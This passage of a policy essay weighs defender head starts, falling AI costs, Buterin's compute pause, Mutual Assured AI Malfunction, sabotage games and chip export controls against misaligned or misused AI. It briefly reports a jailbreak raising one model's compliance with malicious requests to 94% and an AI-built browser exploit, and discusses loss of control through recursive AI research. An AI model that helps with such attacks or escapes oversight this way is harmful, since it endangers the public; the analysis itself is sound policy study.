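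She did not promise that this would work. Someone might discover a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Several threats might also arrive within a few years of each other. She limited the argument to misuse. Societies have often adapted to bad people using dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, so she was much less hopeful about adapting to those.

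Each new capability also needs its own rollout of defenses. If a new capability appeared every year, and defenders had a five-month head start but needed 12 months for the rollout, they would be exposed for seven months of every year even though they completed every project. This problem affects general defenses such as air filters and offline backups less, because one installation can help against many different attacks.

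### When an attacker can afford a capability

A simple formula estimates how long the price alone will keep a capability out of someone's hands. Let C be what the capability costs today, B the budget of the actor a party fears, and k the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C divided by k to the power t. The actor can afford it when this equals B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

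Suppose an attack needs $10 million worth of AI work today and a criminal gang can spend $10,000. This 1,000-fold gap closes in 2.7 years if the cost falls 13-fold a year, and in 6.3 years if it falls threefold. Making the attack ten times more expensive would add 11 months in the faster case and about two years in the slower one.

The figure of 13 comes from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026). They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell sevenfold to tenfold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold a year for mathematics. Roodman notes in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the detailed measurements begin in 2023, though coarser evidence points to a similar rate since 2021.

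This is the rate at which the price of using a finished model falls, so it does not apply to someone who has to train one. It also depends on what AI companies charge. Nils Lehr, a reader, pointed out that investors have been covering these companies' losses, so part of the fall may reflect a subsidy, which a gang running a downloaded model on its own computers would not receive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a smaller fall, fivefold to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Threefold is therefore a reasonable guess for an attacker who already owns the hardware and gains nothing from cheaper chips or competition among sellers.

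Hacking may be closer to programming than to a science exam, and the price of AI programming seems to be falling faster. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted one set of coding results in three ways and got halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months. Over a year, these imply that prices fall by factors of about 31, 370 and 3,200. Because the estimates differ so much and the data covered a fairly short period, only the lowest factor seems safe to use, and only as a rough guide.

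The evidence on training is just as uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a far higher estimate for developers matching a level others have already reached. One commenter thought this was an overestimate.

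| What the actor has to do | Yearly fall in cost (k) | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use a finished model at market prices | 5 to 13 | 4.3 to 2.7 years |
| Use a finished model for programming | 31 or more | 2 years or less |
| Use a finished model on hardware it already owns | About 3 | 6.3 years |
| Train its own model to a known standard | 3 to 60 | 6.3 to 1.7 years |

A constant rate is a simplification. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines steadily between those figures and then holds, a 1,000-fold gap takes about 2.7 years to close, the same as at a constant 13-fold a year. But a tenfold gap closes in seven months instead of 11. A party that fears a well-funded attacker therefore has less time than the average rate suggests.

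For some attacks, C is already below B and the formula doesn't apply. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the Firefox attack described earlier could steal saved passwords when a user merely loaded a web page. The attack cost $1,000 to develop, which most criminal gangs could afford, so they only had to wait until someone published a good enough model.

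### How far behind the followers are

For abilities that are cheap to use, the head start is roughly the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones. The lag has varied but has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026, but its lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open-weight model had replaced it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Mozilla report with a slightly longer estimate. These figures are weak evidence about the private models of Chinese laboratories, which may be closer to the frontier.

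The lag in hacking ability has been longer, though it has shrunk. AISI estimated it at six to ten months through most of 2025, then at the four to seven months mentioned earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, and the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither could complete the hardest one.

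It takes a little longer before people can run a good model at home. Toner wrote that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the lag for models that fit on a consumer graphics card at a year or less.

The most useful case is Project Glasswing, because its organizations knew they had what Fasano and colleagues call a head start for defenders, and tried to use it. They had 143 days to look for flaws in critical software, from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, to the release of GLM-5.3's weights on August 28. But users of that software could install a fix only after its maintainer released it. They had four months to install a fix released in late April, but about six weeks for one released in mid-July,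 which is less than organizations usually take to fix even half of the flaws that hackers are already exploiting.

The same 143 days would not have been enough to install better ventilation in a country's hospitals, and a government might have needed most of that time to approve the budget. A state could try to lengthen the lag by denying chips to its rivals, but it would still have to use the extra months well.

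### The case for relying on resilience

Some people think that resilience should be the main strategy even if head starts are short. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defenses across society. Containment fails completely if someone steals or publishes the one restricted model, but a country with ten kinds of defense can lose one and still have nine. The essay also warns that governments that neglect resilience now may later have to take harsher, less effective measures.

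RAND's AGI Rideout strategy applies this thinking to rivalry between states. It seeks neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race would come from a belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on what stabilized the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, when a country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack had less to fear from a rival that moved first. They also want leaders to keep more options open.

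The United States could begin this strategy without China's consent and without knowing who is ahead. China could adopt the same strategy, and a middle power could adopt at least the resilience part. But the strategy does not slow AI development. Countries that adopt it accept that they and their rivals will keep building systems that may be misaligned, with only as much time for safety work as the race allows. Deterrence does little to reduce that danger, because a misaligned system may not respond to threats against the country that built it.

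Jackson's endurance strategy is about economic and national advantage more than war. Jackson divides the competition into a sprint to advanced AI and a marathon of putting it to use, a distinction borrowed from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Success in the marathon depends on the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. There seems to be plenty of room to outperform others at this. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

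Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI. Country A starts two years before country B, but A loses 40 a year to AI incidents and B loses only 20. A nets 60 a year and B nets 80, so B's total gain catches up with A's eight years after A started. If A loses only 30 a year, B catches up 16 years after A started. A modest advantage in resilience can therefore make up for a late start if the competition lasts long enough.

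That condition shows that the strategy accepts the risk of a catastrophe neither country could survive. Jackson deliberately focuses on futures between radical abundance and human extinction, in which AI accidents are frequent and some cost billions, but countries recover from them. If an unsurvivable catastrophe also had a 5% chance of happening each year, the two countries would have a 66% chance of getting through eight years and a 44% chance of getting through 16. B's greater resilience to ordinary accidents would not improve those odds.

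Jackson also argues that resilience matters more as incidents become more severe and spread more easily. This is true, but a country's own measures help least against incidents that spread through suppliers and shared services, as the customers of NotPetya's victims found. The strategy works best for a country that expects many moderate accidents and can repair most of the damage itself.

### Buterin's pause button

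Critics who thought that AGI might be three years away, and superintelligence another three, told Buterin that his defenses would come too late. He replied with two measures, liability and a cut in computing power, and *d/acc*, written in January 2025, explains how they would work.

Under the liability rules, someone who caused harm with AI would have to pay for it. Buterin thought users were the best people to hold liable because they decide what an AI does. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that build models or offer them as a service. Making the owners of hijacked equipment liable as well would give a laboratory a strong reason to secure its machines, which would also benefit its neighbors. But Buterin expected an army to be the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he acknowledged that liability would not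 solve that problem.

The stronger measure would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, which would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. All three would normally sign, and developers would hardly notice, but in an emergency any one of the bodies could stop the hardware by refusing.

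The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one company's or one army's computers running without authorizing all the others. Buterin saw this as an advantage over a legal shutdown order, because governments would be tempted to exempt their own forces from it. Inspectors could check hardware at random. Laptops would be exempt, and the annoyance of having to go online every week would discourage anyone from extending the system to them.

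Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to start a pause and hard to end one. It also makes accidental pauses likely. If each body had a 1% chance of missing its signature in any given week, the chance of at least one unplanned worldwide pause within a year would be 79%. Even at 0.1%, it would be about 14%. The bodies would need backup systems and perhaps a grace period, though a long grace period would make the pause less useful in an emergency.

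Better algorithms would gradually undo the cut. If they reduce the computing power needed for training threefold a year, developers with a tenth of their old capacity would need 2.1 years to regain their earlier level, and developers with a hundredth would need 4.2 years. Both are longer than the planned pause. At the disputed rate of 60-fold a year, these times shrink to about seven and 14 months. The true rate would probably fall during a pause, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

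Buterin called liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop can probably do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. If the supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful as the laptop, his rule of thumb implies a tenfold gain each year, close to the measured yearly fall in the cost of using AI. He wanted the pause so that people would have time to finish the defenses.

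No party could create this pause by itself. A lock on Nvidia's chips would not affect a data center full of Huawei's, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would want to install one while the other's machines ran freely. Chips already in use would have no lock. Buterin is one of the best-known advocates of decentralized defense, but he wanted three international bodies to be able to stop most of the world's AI computing. He opposed a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China. Buterin preferred to limit everyone equally and do "the hard work of actually trying to cooperate".

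### Using the time, and the urgency to negotiate

Buterin thought that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That may be an exaggeration, but it is a good reason not to judge a defense only by the months it adds. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, along with the stronger infrastructure and advance planning mentioned earlier. A government can start on all of these without knowing what the attack will be. Developers can use the same months for safety research, which matters more for misaligned systems because patches and stockpiles do little about the cause of the misalignment.

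Negotiations are hard to finish within a head start of a few months. If negotiators take 30 months to agree on restricting a hacking ability that spreads in five, the restriction will come two years too late. They would do better to negotiate about abilities that nobody has yet, or about rules that apply to any new model. Building defenses in the meantime would limit the damage from abilities that spread before the talks end.

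But success at defense may make governments less eager to negotiate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game and finds that shared risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. A party that has protected itself from most of those risks has less to gain from cooperating. In the earlier example of four other parties, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agreement that halved each party's risk would lower the danger to an undefended party from 18.5% to 9.6%. For a party whose defenses stop 90% of the harm, it would lower the danger only from 2% to 1%. The well-defended party might demand much more in return for signing, or not negotiate at all.

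Fear has helped rivals reach agreements in the past. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after more than four years of unsuccessful test-ban talks. But good defenses could also make a government more willing to sign, because it would lose less if its rival cheated. It might then accept an agreement with fewer inspections, which its rival's army would tolerate more easily.

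## Stopping a rival by sabotage or by denying it chips

A government that can't protect itself from a rival's choices can try to restrict them, either by threatening to sabotage an AI project it considers too dangerous or by denying the rival the chips needed to build one. Neither needs the rival's consent, so both are alternatives to an agreement for anyone who doubts that d can be high enough.

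Few parties can sabotage a rival or deny it chips. Brazil can't credibly threaten an American data center, and a company that broke into a competitor's would be committing a crime. The Netherlands has unusual power for a country of its size because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The paper argues that a state expecting either outcome would rather sabotage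 the project than wait. If all the major powers know this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on acting first. A comparison in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps explain why. Let V be what a country would gain from a successful nuclear first strike, I the cost of striking, D the damage if the rival retaliates, and π the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal. Striking pays only if

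V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 1,000, V must exceed 1,020. Doubling D raises the threshold to 2,020, so the threat of worse retaliation makes a strike less attractive. In that paper's race to AGI, the winner dominates the loser in every field and the loser can't retaliate, so the leader faces no such threat. Under MAIM, rivals therefore make their threat earlier, while they can still carry it out.

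Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centers, though they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be an ordinary military confrontation. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

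To deter a rival this way, a state must be able to see what the rival is doing, disrupt it, and convince the rival that it would. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal within days of its publication and doubted that it would work (*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja, colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, responded to them and other critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

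#### Seeing the rival's progress

Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show what its computers are working on. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state might therefore miss the signs of a breakthrough until its rival is already dominant, or might mistake normal activity for a threat and attack.

Reducing false alarms about a rival's projects tends to increase the number of dangerous projects missed. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival has started a project that would justify sabotage. If intelligence agencies would notice such a project 90% of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one, only about 16% of their alarms would be correct. If waiting for stronger evidence cut false alarms to 1% of those years and detection to 60%, about 55% of alarms would be correct,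 but the agencies would miss 40% of dangerous projects.

Rehman and colleagues warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, and that MAIM would give them agreed steps and regular communication. This is a fair point about the temptation to attack, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects may find it harder to ignore a doubtful report.

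A state must also detect the danger in time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, as a reason for sabotage. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. If a government needs six weeks to detect a recursion and four more to decide and act, it would be too late to stop one that takes three weeks, but would have more than six months to spare if the recursion took nine months.

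The threshold is also hard to locate from outside. Developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, and a laboratory could pass from mostly automated to fully automated work without building anything new. Mazarr and his colleagues considered the lack of a clear threshold a serious weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. But both sides would notice a power cut, whereas a laboratory's own staff might disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

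#### Being able to disrupt it

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is easy to disrupt. The most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Most laboratories have weak security, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would be slow and expensive, leaving a developer less to spend on competing.

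*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by Mazarr, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. The two sides of this debate may have different aims in mind. Delaying one project by a few months is much easier than stopping a country with many laboratories and data centers from trying again.

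Past attacks on nuclear programs had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret program that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Both targets were single buildings in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI developer's government might have nuclear weapons, and a developer that lost one data center could move to another, especially if it had copies of its model.

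MAIM also conflicts with some of the unilateral defenses described earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But security against saboteurs also protects a laboratory from thieves who want its weights. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy calls for more resilience, which the United States can't easily combine with Hendrycks and Khoja's advice.

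#### Being believed

Rehman and colleagues doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would work, because a state that stops its own program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. The threatened state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose a state would gain 100 units from a program's success, lose 10 by continuing it, and gain nothing by abandoning it. If sabotage would harm only the program, the state should continue unless the chance of being stopped is above 90%. If sabotage would also do 50 units of damage elsewhere, that threshold falls to 60%. The higher steps of escalation can therefore strengthen the threat, but they are also the most likely to start a war, so threats to take them are harder to believe.

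Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less risky methods if the threats focused on recursion. If it kept going and refused to negotiate, others would have clearer evidence of its intentions. They don't expect a state facing such a response to continue regardless of the consequences.

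Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defense, because they regard an attempt to dominate everyone through superintelligence as the real act of coercion. Which description seems right may depend on one's country. American companies have the strongest models, so their projects are the ones China would have most reason to sabotage, and few Americans would accept that as Chinese self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja also acknowledge that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

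They also say that MAIM needs no attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. That may be true of deterrence, but after an unexplained fire at a data center, the owner would have to guess whether it was sabotage and who was behind it. The officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise couldn't choose a response until they knew who had attacked. A government that already expected sabotage might also mistake an accident for an attack.

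#### A substitute for agreements, or a step toward them

Hendrycks and Khoja present sabotage as a temporary measure rather than a lasting alternative to agreements. They hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. A minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions include inspections and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to help bring these about, because states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason.

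AI 2040's *Plan A*, by the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", where each could destroy the others' computing power. They also delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Publishing the research would make it easier for a state to see what its rivals are doing, but a state can't make a rival publish by acting alone.

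### RAND's sabotage game

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make most sabotage unnecessary. Root models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game in which they do sabotage each other. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium both sabotage. The table shows a game with this structure, using illustrative numbers, with the American payoff first in each pair.

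| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so each ends up with 1 when it could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

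Repeating such a game often makes cooperation possible, because each side can punish the other later. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. If both countries always cooperate, each can expect a total of 30. A country that sabotages in the first round gets 4 for that round, but if its rival responds with sabotage in every later round, its expected total is 13.

Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable, and that "wonder weapons", which a breakthrough in AGI might make possible, do the same. The illustrative game suggests how these two effects could combine. Suppose that sabotaging a cooperative rival brings a 70% chance of a permanent advantage, so that the saboteur gets 4 in every later round and the rival can never punish it. The expected value of sabotage rises from 13 to 31.9, slightly more than the 30 from cooperation.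 A longer future then makes sabotage more tempting, because the winner has longer to benefit from its advantage.

When countries can strike preemptively, fear of being attacked becomes another reason to attack. Suppose a country's payoff is 3 if neither side strikes, −2 if it strikes first and −10 if its rival does. It does better to wait if it trusts its rival, but to strike if it thinks the chance of being struck is above about 38%. Its rival can make the same calculation, so news that one side is preparing to strike may lead the other to strike first, even if neither wanted a conflict.

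#### Whether it has to be a prisoner's dilemma

These results depend on a country gaining more from sabotage than from cooperation when its rival cooperates. If the 4 in the table were 2.5, perhaps because a hostile race would make a catastrophe more likely, the United States would do better by cooperating when China cooperates, and mutual cooperation would become an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage would remain one too, because a country that expects sabotage would still get 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. The two countries would then have a problem of trust, as in the game by Abraham and colleagues when the shared danger was high.

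Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this describes a race to superintelligence. The United States might be persuaded to race by two assumptions, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race also makes war between great powers more likely, because the loser has so much to fear. They argue that it also increases the danger of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

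*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out the outcomes a government would have to compare when two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races may win supremacy, lose to its rival but still enjoy some of the benefits, or suffer a catastrophe along with its rival. Someone who thinks losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will see little reason to pause, while someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely will see little value in competing for supremacy. Root's opening game and the more hopeful games therefore differ mostly in their payoffs, which nobody can measure. A government also has to guess what its rival believes about those payoffs.

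### Denying a rival the chips

Export controls are a less violent way to hold a rival back. Their supporters usually aim to keep its AI program well behind rather than stop it. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

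The argument for denying China chips is that computing power is the most important ingredient for the best models and the one China lacks. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and has trouble producing enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the American AI sector would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's if chip controls were tighter. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

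Anthropic argues that a large lead would also make AI safer. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The 2013 race model supports this. When the two teams' capabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, the chance of disaster was 70%. When the weaker team's capability was 0.2, the stronger team could take more precautions and still win, and the chance of disaster was 30%.

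#### Smuggling, Chinese chips and efficiency

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. Anthropic attributes this to the talent of Chinese researchers and to gaps in the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The controls don't prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not their remote use. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, narrows the gap further.

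China also makes better chips than American officials once expected. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC without the most advanced machines. Making such chips in the numbers that AI needs has proved harder. Anthropic points out that China was spending heavily on its chip industry long before the controls, and sees little evidence that the controls have helped China catch up.

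Efficiency may be a larger problem for the controls. Meta needed about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek released a model that did at least as well on many tests. DeepSeek reported training it in 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the difference is still large.

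The formula for falling costs gives a rough idea of how long a shortage of computing power delays a rival. If a developer has 1/g of the leader's computing power, and the amount needed for a given result falls by a factor of k each year, its delay in years is

t = ln(g) / ln(k)

If g is 11, the delay is about 26 months when k is 3, but only seven months when k is at the disputed rate of 60. Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months requires k to be between 3.3 and 11, so it is plausible but not certain.

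The same calculation applies to the present. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If efficiency triples each year, that should put China about 21 months behind, but by Raschka's measure its best open-weight model was only three months behind in December 2026. Tighter controls would help a great deal if smuggling, rented chips and distillation explain the difference, but less if faster gains in efficiency do. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, so a country with fewer chips should fall behind in efficiency too. This is less true of methods that a developer can read about or copy from a rival's model.

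China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced much stricter export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers of chips, cars and weapons need. It suspended the new controls a few weeks later as part of a trade truce. Denial therefore works best for whichever country depends less on the other.

### What a lead would leave unsolved

A lead gives defenders more time. Anthropic expects that, with the lead it describes, China would not match a major American advance of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. A year or more is long enough to install most patches and develop some vaccines. But a lead only delays the risk from a careless rival. Once the rival reaches the same ability, it can still release the weights, and it may take fewer precautions than before because it is trying to catch up.

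There are already reasons to worry about those precautions. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Restricting chips does not directly improve safety testing or safeguards. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and that the talks would be most productive if the United States were far ahead. But China might see less reason to listen to a country trying to keep it behind.

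A lead also doesn't protect against a misaligned system that the leader builds. In the earlier example, a party with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe faced four others with a 5% chance each and had no defenses, so its total risk was 26.7%. Suppose two of the four are in the country that can't get chips, and the restriction halves the risk from each. The total falls to 22.8%. If the leader uses the extra time to halve its own risk, the total falls to 18.5%. But if it hurries to protect its lead and its own risk doubles to 20%, the total rises to 31.4%, which is higher than if it had never restricted the chips.

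The value of a lead therefore depends on whether the leader would slow down. A company with a comfortable lead over China may still have close American competitors, which export controls don't affect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new models within weeks of each other in late 2026.

An attempt to turn a lead into permanent dominance would be even more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not accept a secret American project to build superintelligence first, and that it would provoke the hostile response it was meant to prevent. Peter Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the case for MAIM rests on the premise that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the world. He and Oscar Delaney questioned whether any country could gain such an advantage when the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and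 Khoja reply that recursive AI improvement could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. If they are right, the growing lead in Anthropic's better scenario might itself prompt China to consider sabotage. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, China has less reason to attack, but a lead is also worth less.

Third countries would have little say in these decisions. Anthropic wants the United States to export its AI widely, partly to keep Chinese companies from winning poorer markets with cheap models and data centers. A country that bought American systems might get better ones, but the order of June 2026 showed that it could lose them overnight. If Washington barred Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, data center owners in Southeast Asia would lose customers. The controls also would not protect anyone from the careless release of an American AI system.

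### Which of the four dangers coercion can reach

Coercion works best before a rival has finished building a misaligned system. A project to develop superintelligence probably needs many chips in a few large data centers, which other states can find, threaten or keep from growing. The threat might also persuade a government to avoid a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and which is one of the most likely ways to lose control. Once a misaligned system has spread to other computers, destroying the data center where it began achieves little.

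Coercion is much less effective against reckless deployment. No government seems likely to attack a Chinese data center to prevent the release of a model like GLM-5.3, which was months behind the American leaders and did not threaten any state's survival. Chip controls might have delayed the model, but they couldn't have improved Z.ai's safeguards. Threatening a rival's military AI would be riskier, especially if the same computers supported its nuclear forces, because the rival might see an attack on them as the start of a war.

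Preparing for sabotage would probably make shared infrastructure less safe. An agency that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's computers has a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of helping to fix them. The NSA, for example, kept quiet about a Windows flaw that later helped NotPetya spread. Malicious software aimed at one laboratory could spread beyond it in the same way. Chip controls don't have this drawback, but they offer little protection, since the Firefox attack needed only about $1,000 of AI work.

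The effect on race pressure is more mixed. If denial puts a rival far behind, both sides may feel less need to hurry, and a believable threat of sabotage could discourage the most reckless projects. But a country that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its work, disperse its data centers and finish early, all of which make its intentions harder to judge. By imposing chip controls, the United States also shows China that it means to stay ahead. This is a more severe form of the security dilemma, because these measures are meant to weaken the rival.

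## What agreements among rivals can add, and where they fail

To get better safeguards on GLM-5.3, a foreign government would have needed the consent of Beijing or Z.ai, and probably something to offer in return. The case for seeking such agreements rests on four premises:

1. Some grave AI risks come from other parties' choices.
2. A party's own defenses stop only part of the resulting harm.
3. Coercion does not reliably change those choices.
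4. An agreement can change them, if the parties keep it.

If all four are true, defense cannot replace agreement. This leaves open whether rivals can reach an agreement and whether it would be worth what they give up for it. It also gives no reason to stop building defenses.

### Objections to the four premises

Premise 1 may matter less if most attackers are criminals or terrorists. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers, such as an engineered disease or an attack on critical infrastructure, and suggests that few of the deliberate ones would come from other great powers. An agreement between the United States and China might then not bind the most likely attackers. But criminals rarely train advanced models themselves. They use models that developers have released or failed to protect, and governments can set rules for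 developers.

Someone might accept premise 2 and still think defenses are good enough. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps", and many of its discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing. Defenders could then adapt to one step at a time. This would probably raise d for cyberattacks and disease, but it would raise d much less for a rival's nuclear launch after a false alarm, where d is close to zero. The premise is hard to deny, and the main disagreement is about whether the remaining harm is large enough to justify the drawbacks of an agreement.

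Agreements are unreliable too, as a supporter of coercion could reply to premise 3, and that is a good reason not to depend on signatures alone. But agreements and coercion can work together. The most ambitious draft treaty provides for sanctions and, if necessary, the disruption of forbidden projects. A threat is easier to believe when many states have agreed in advance on what would trigger it, and the threatened state then knows how to avoid it.

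Governments may keep an agreement only while doing so requires little sacrifice. If one side slows AI development while the other secretly continues, the side that complied may end up worse off than with no agreement. Some treaties have failed this way, while others have lasted because cheating brought little benefit or was detected. Whether an agreement lasts depends largely on what the parties promise.

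### Three depths of agreement

Rivals could promise to warn each other about accidents, to slow down under agreed conditions, or to stop building more powerful systems.

| Danger | Incident notices and hotlines | Joint pacing with shared tests | Verified halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless deployment | Warn neighbors after an accident, and may keep a false alarm from growing | Delays a system until it passes tests that both sides accept | Prevents more powerful models, but not careless use of existing ones |
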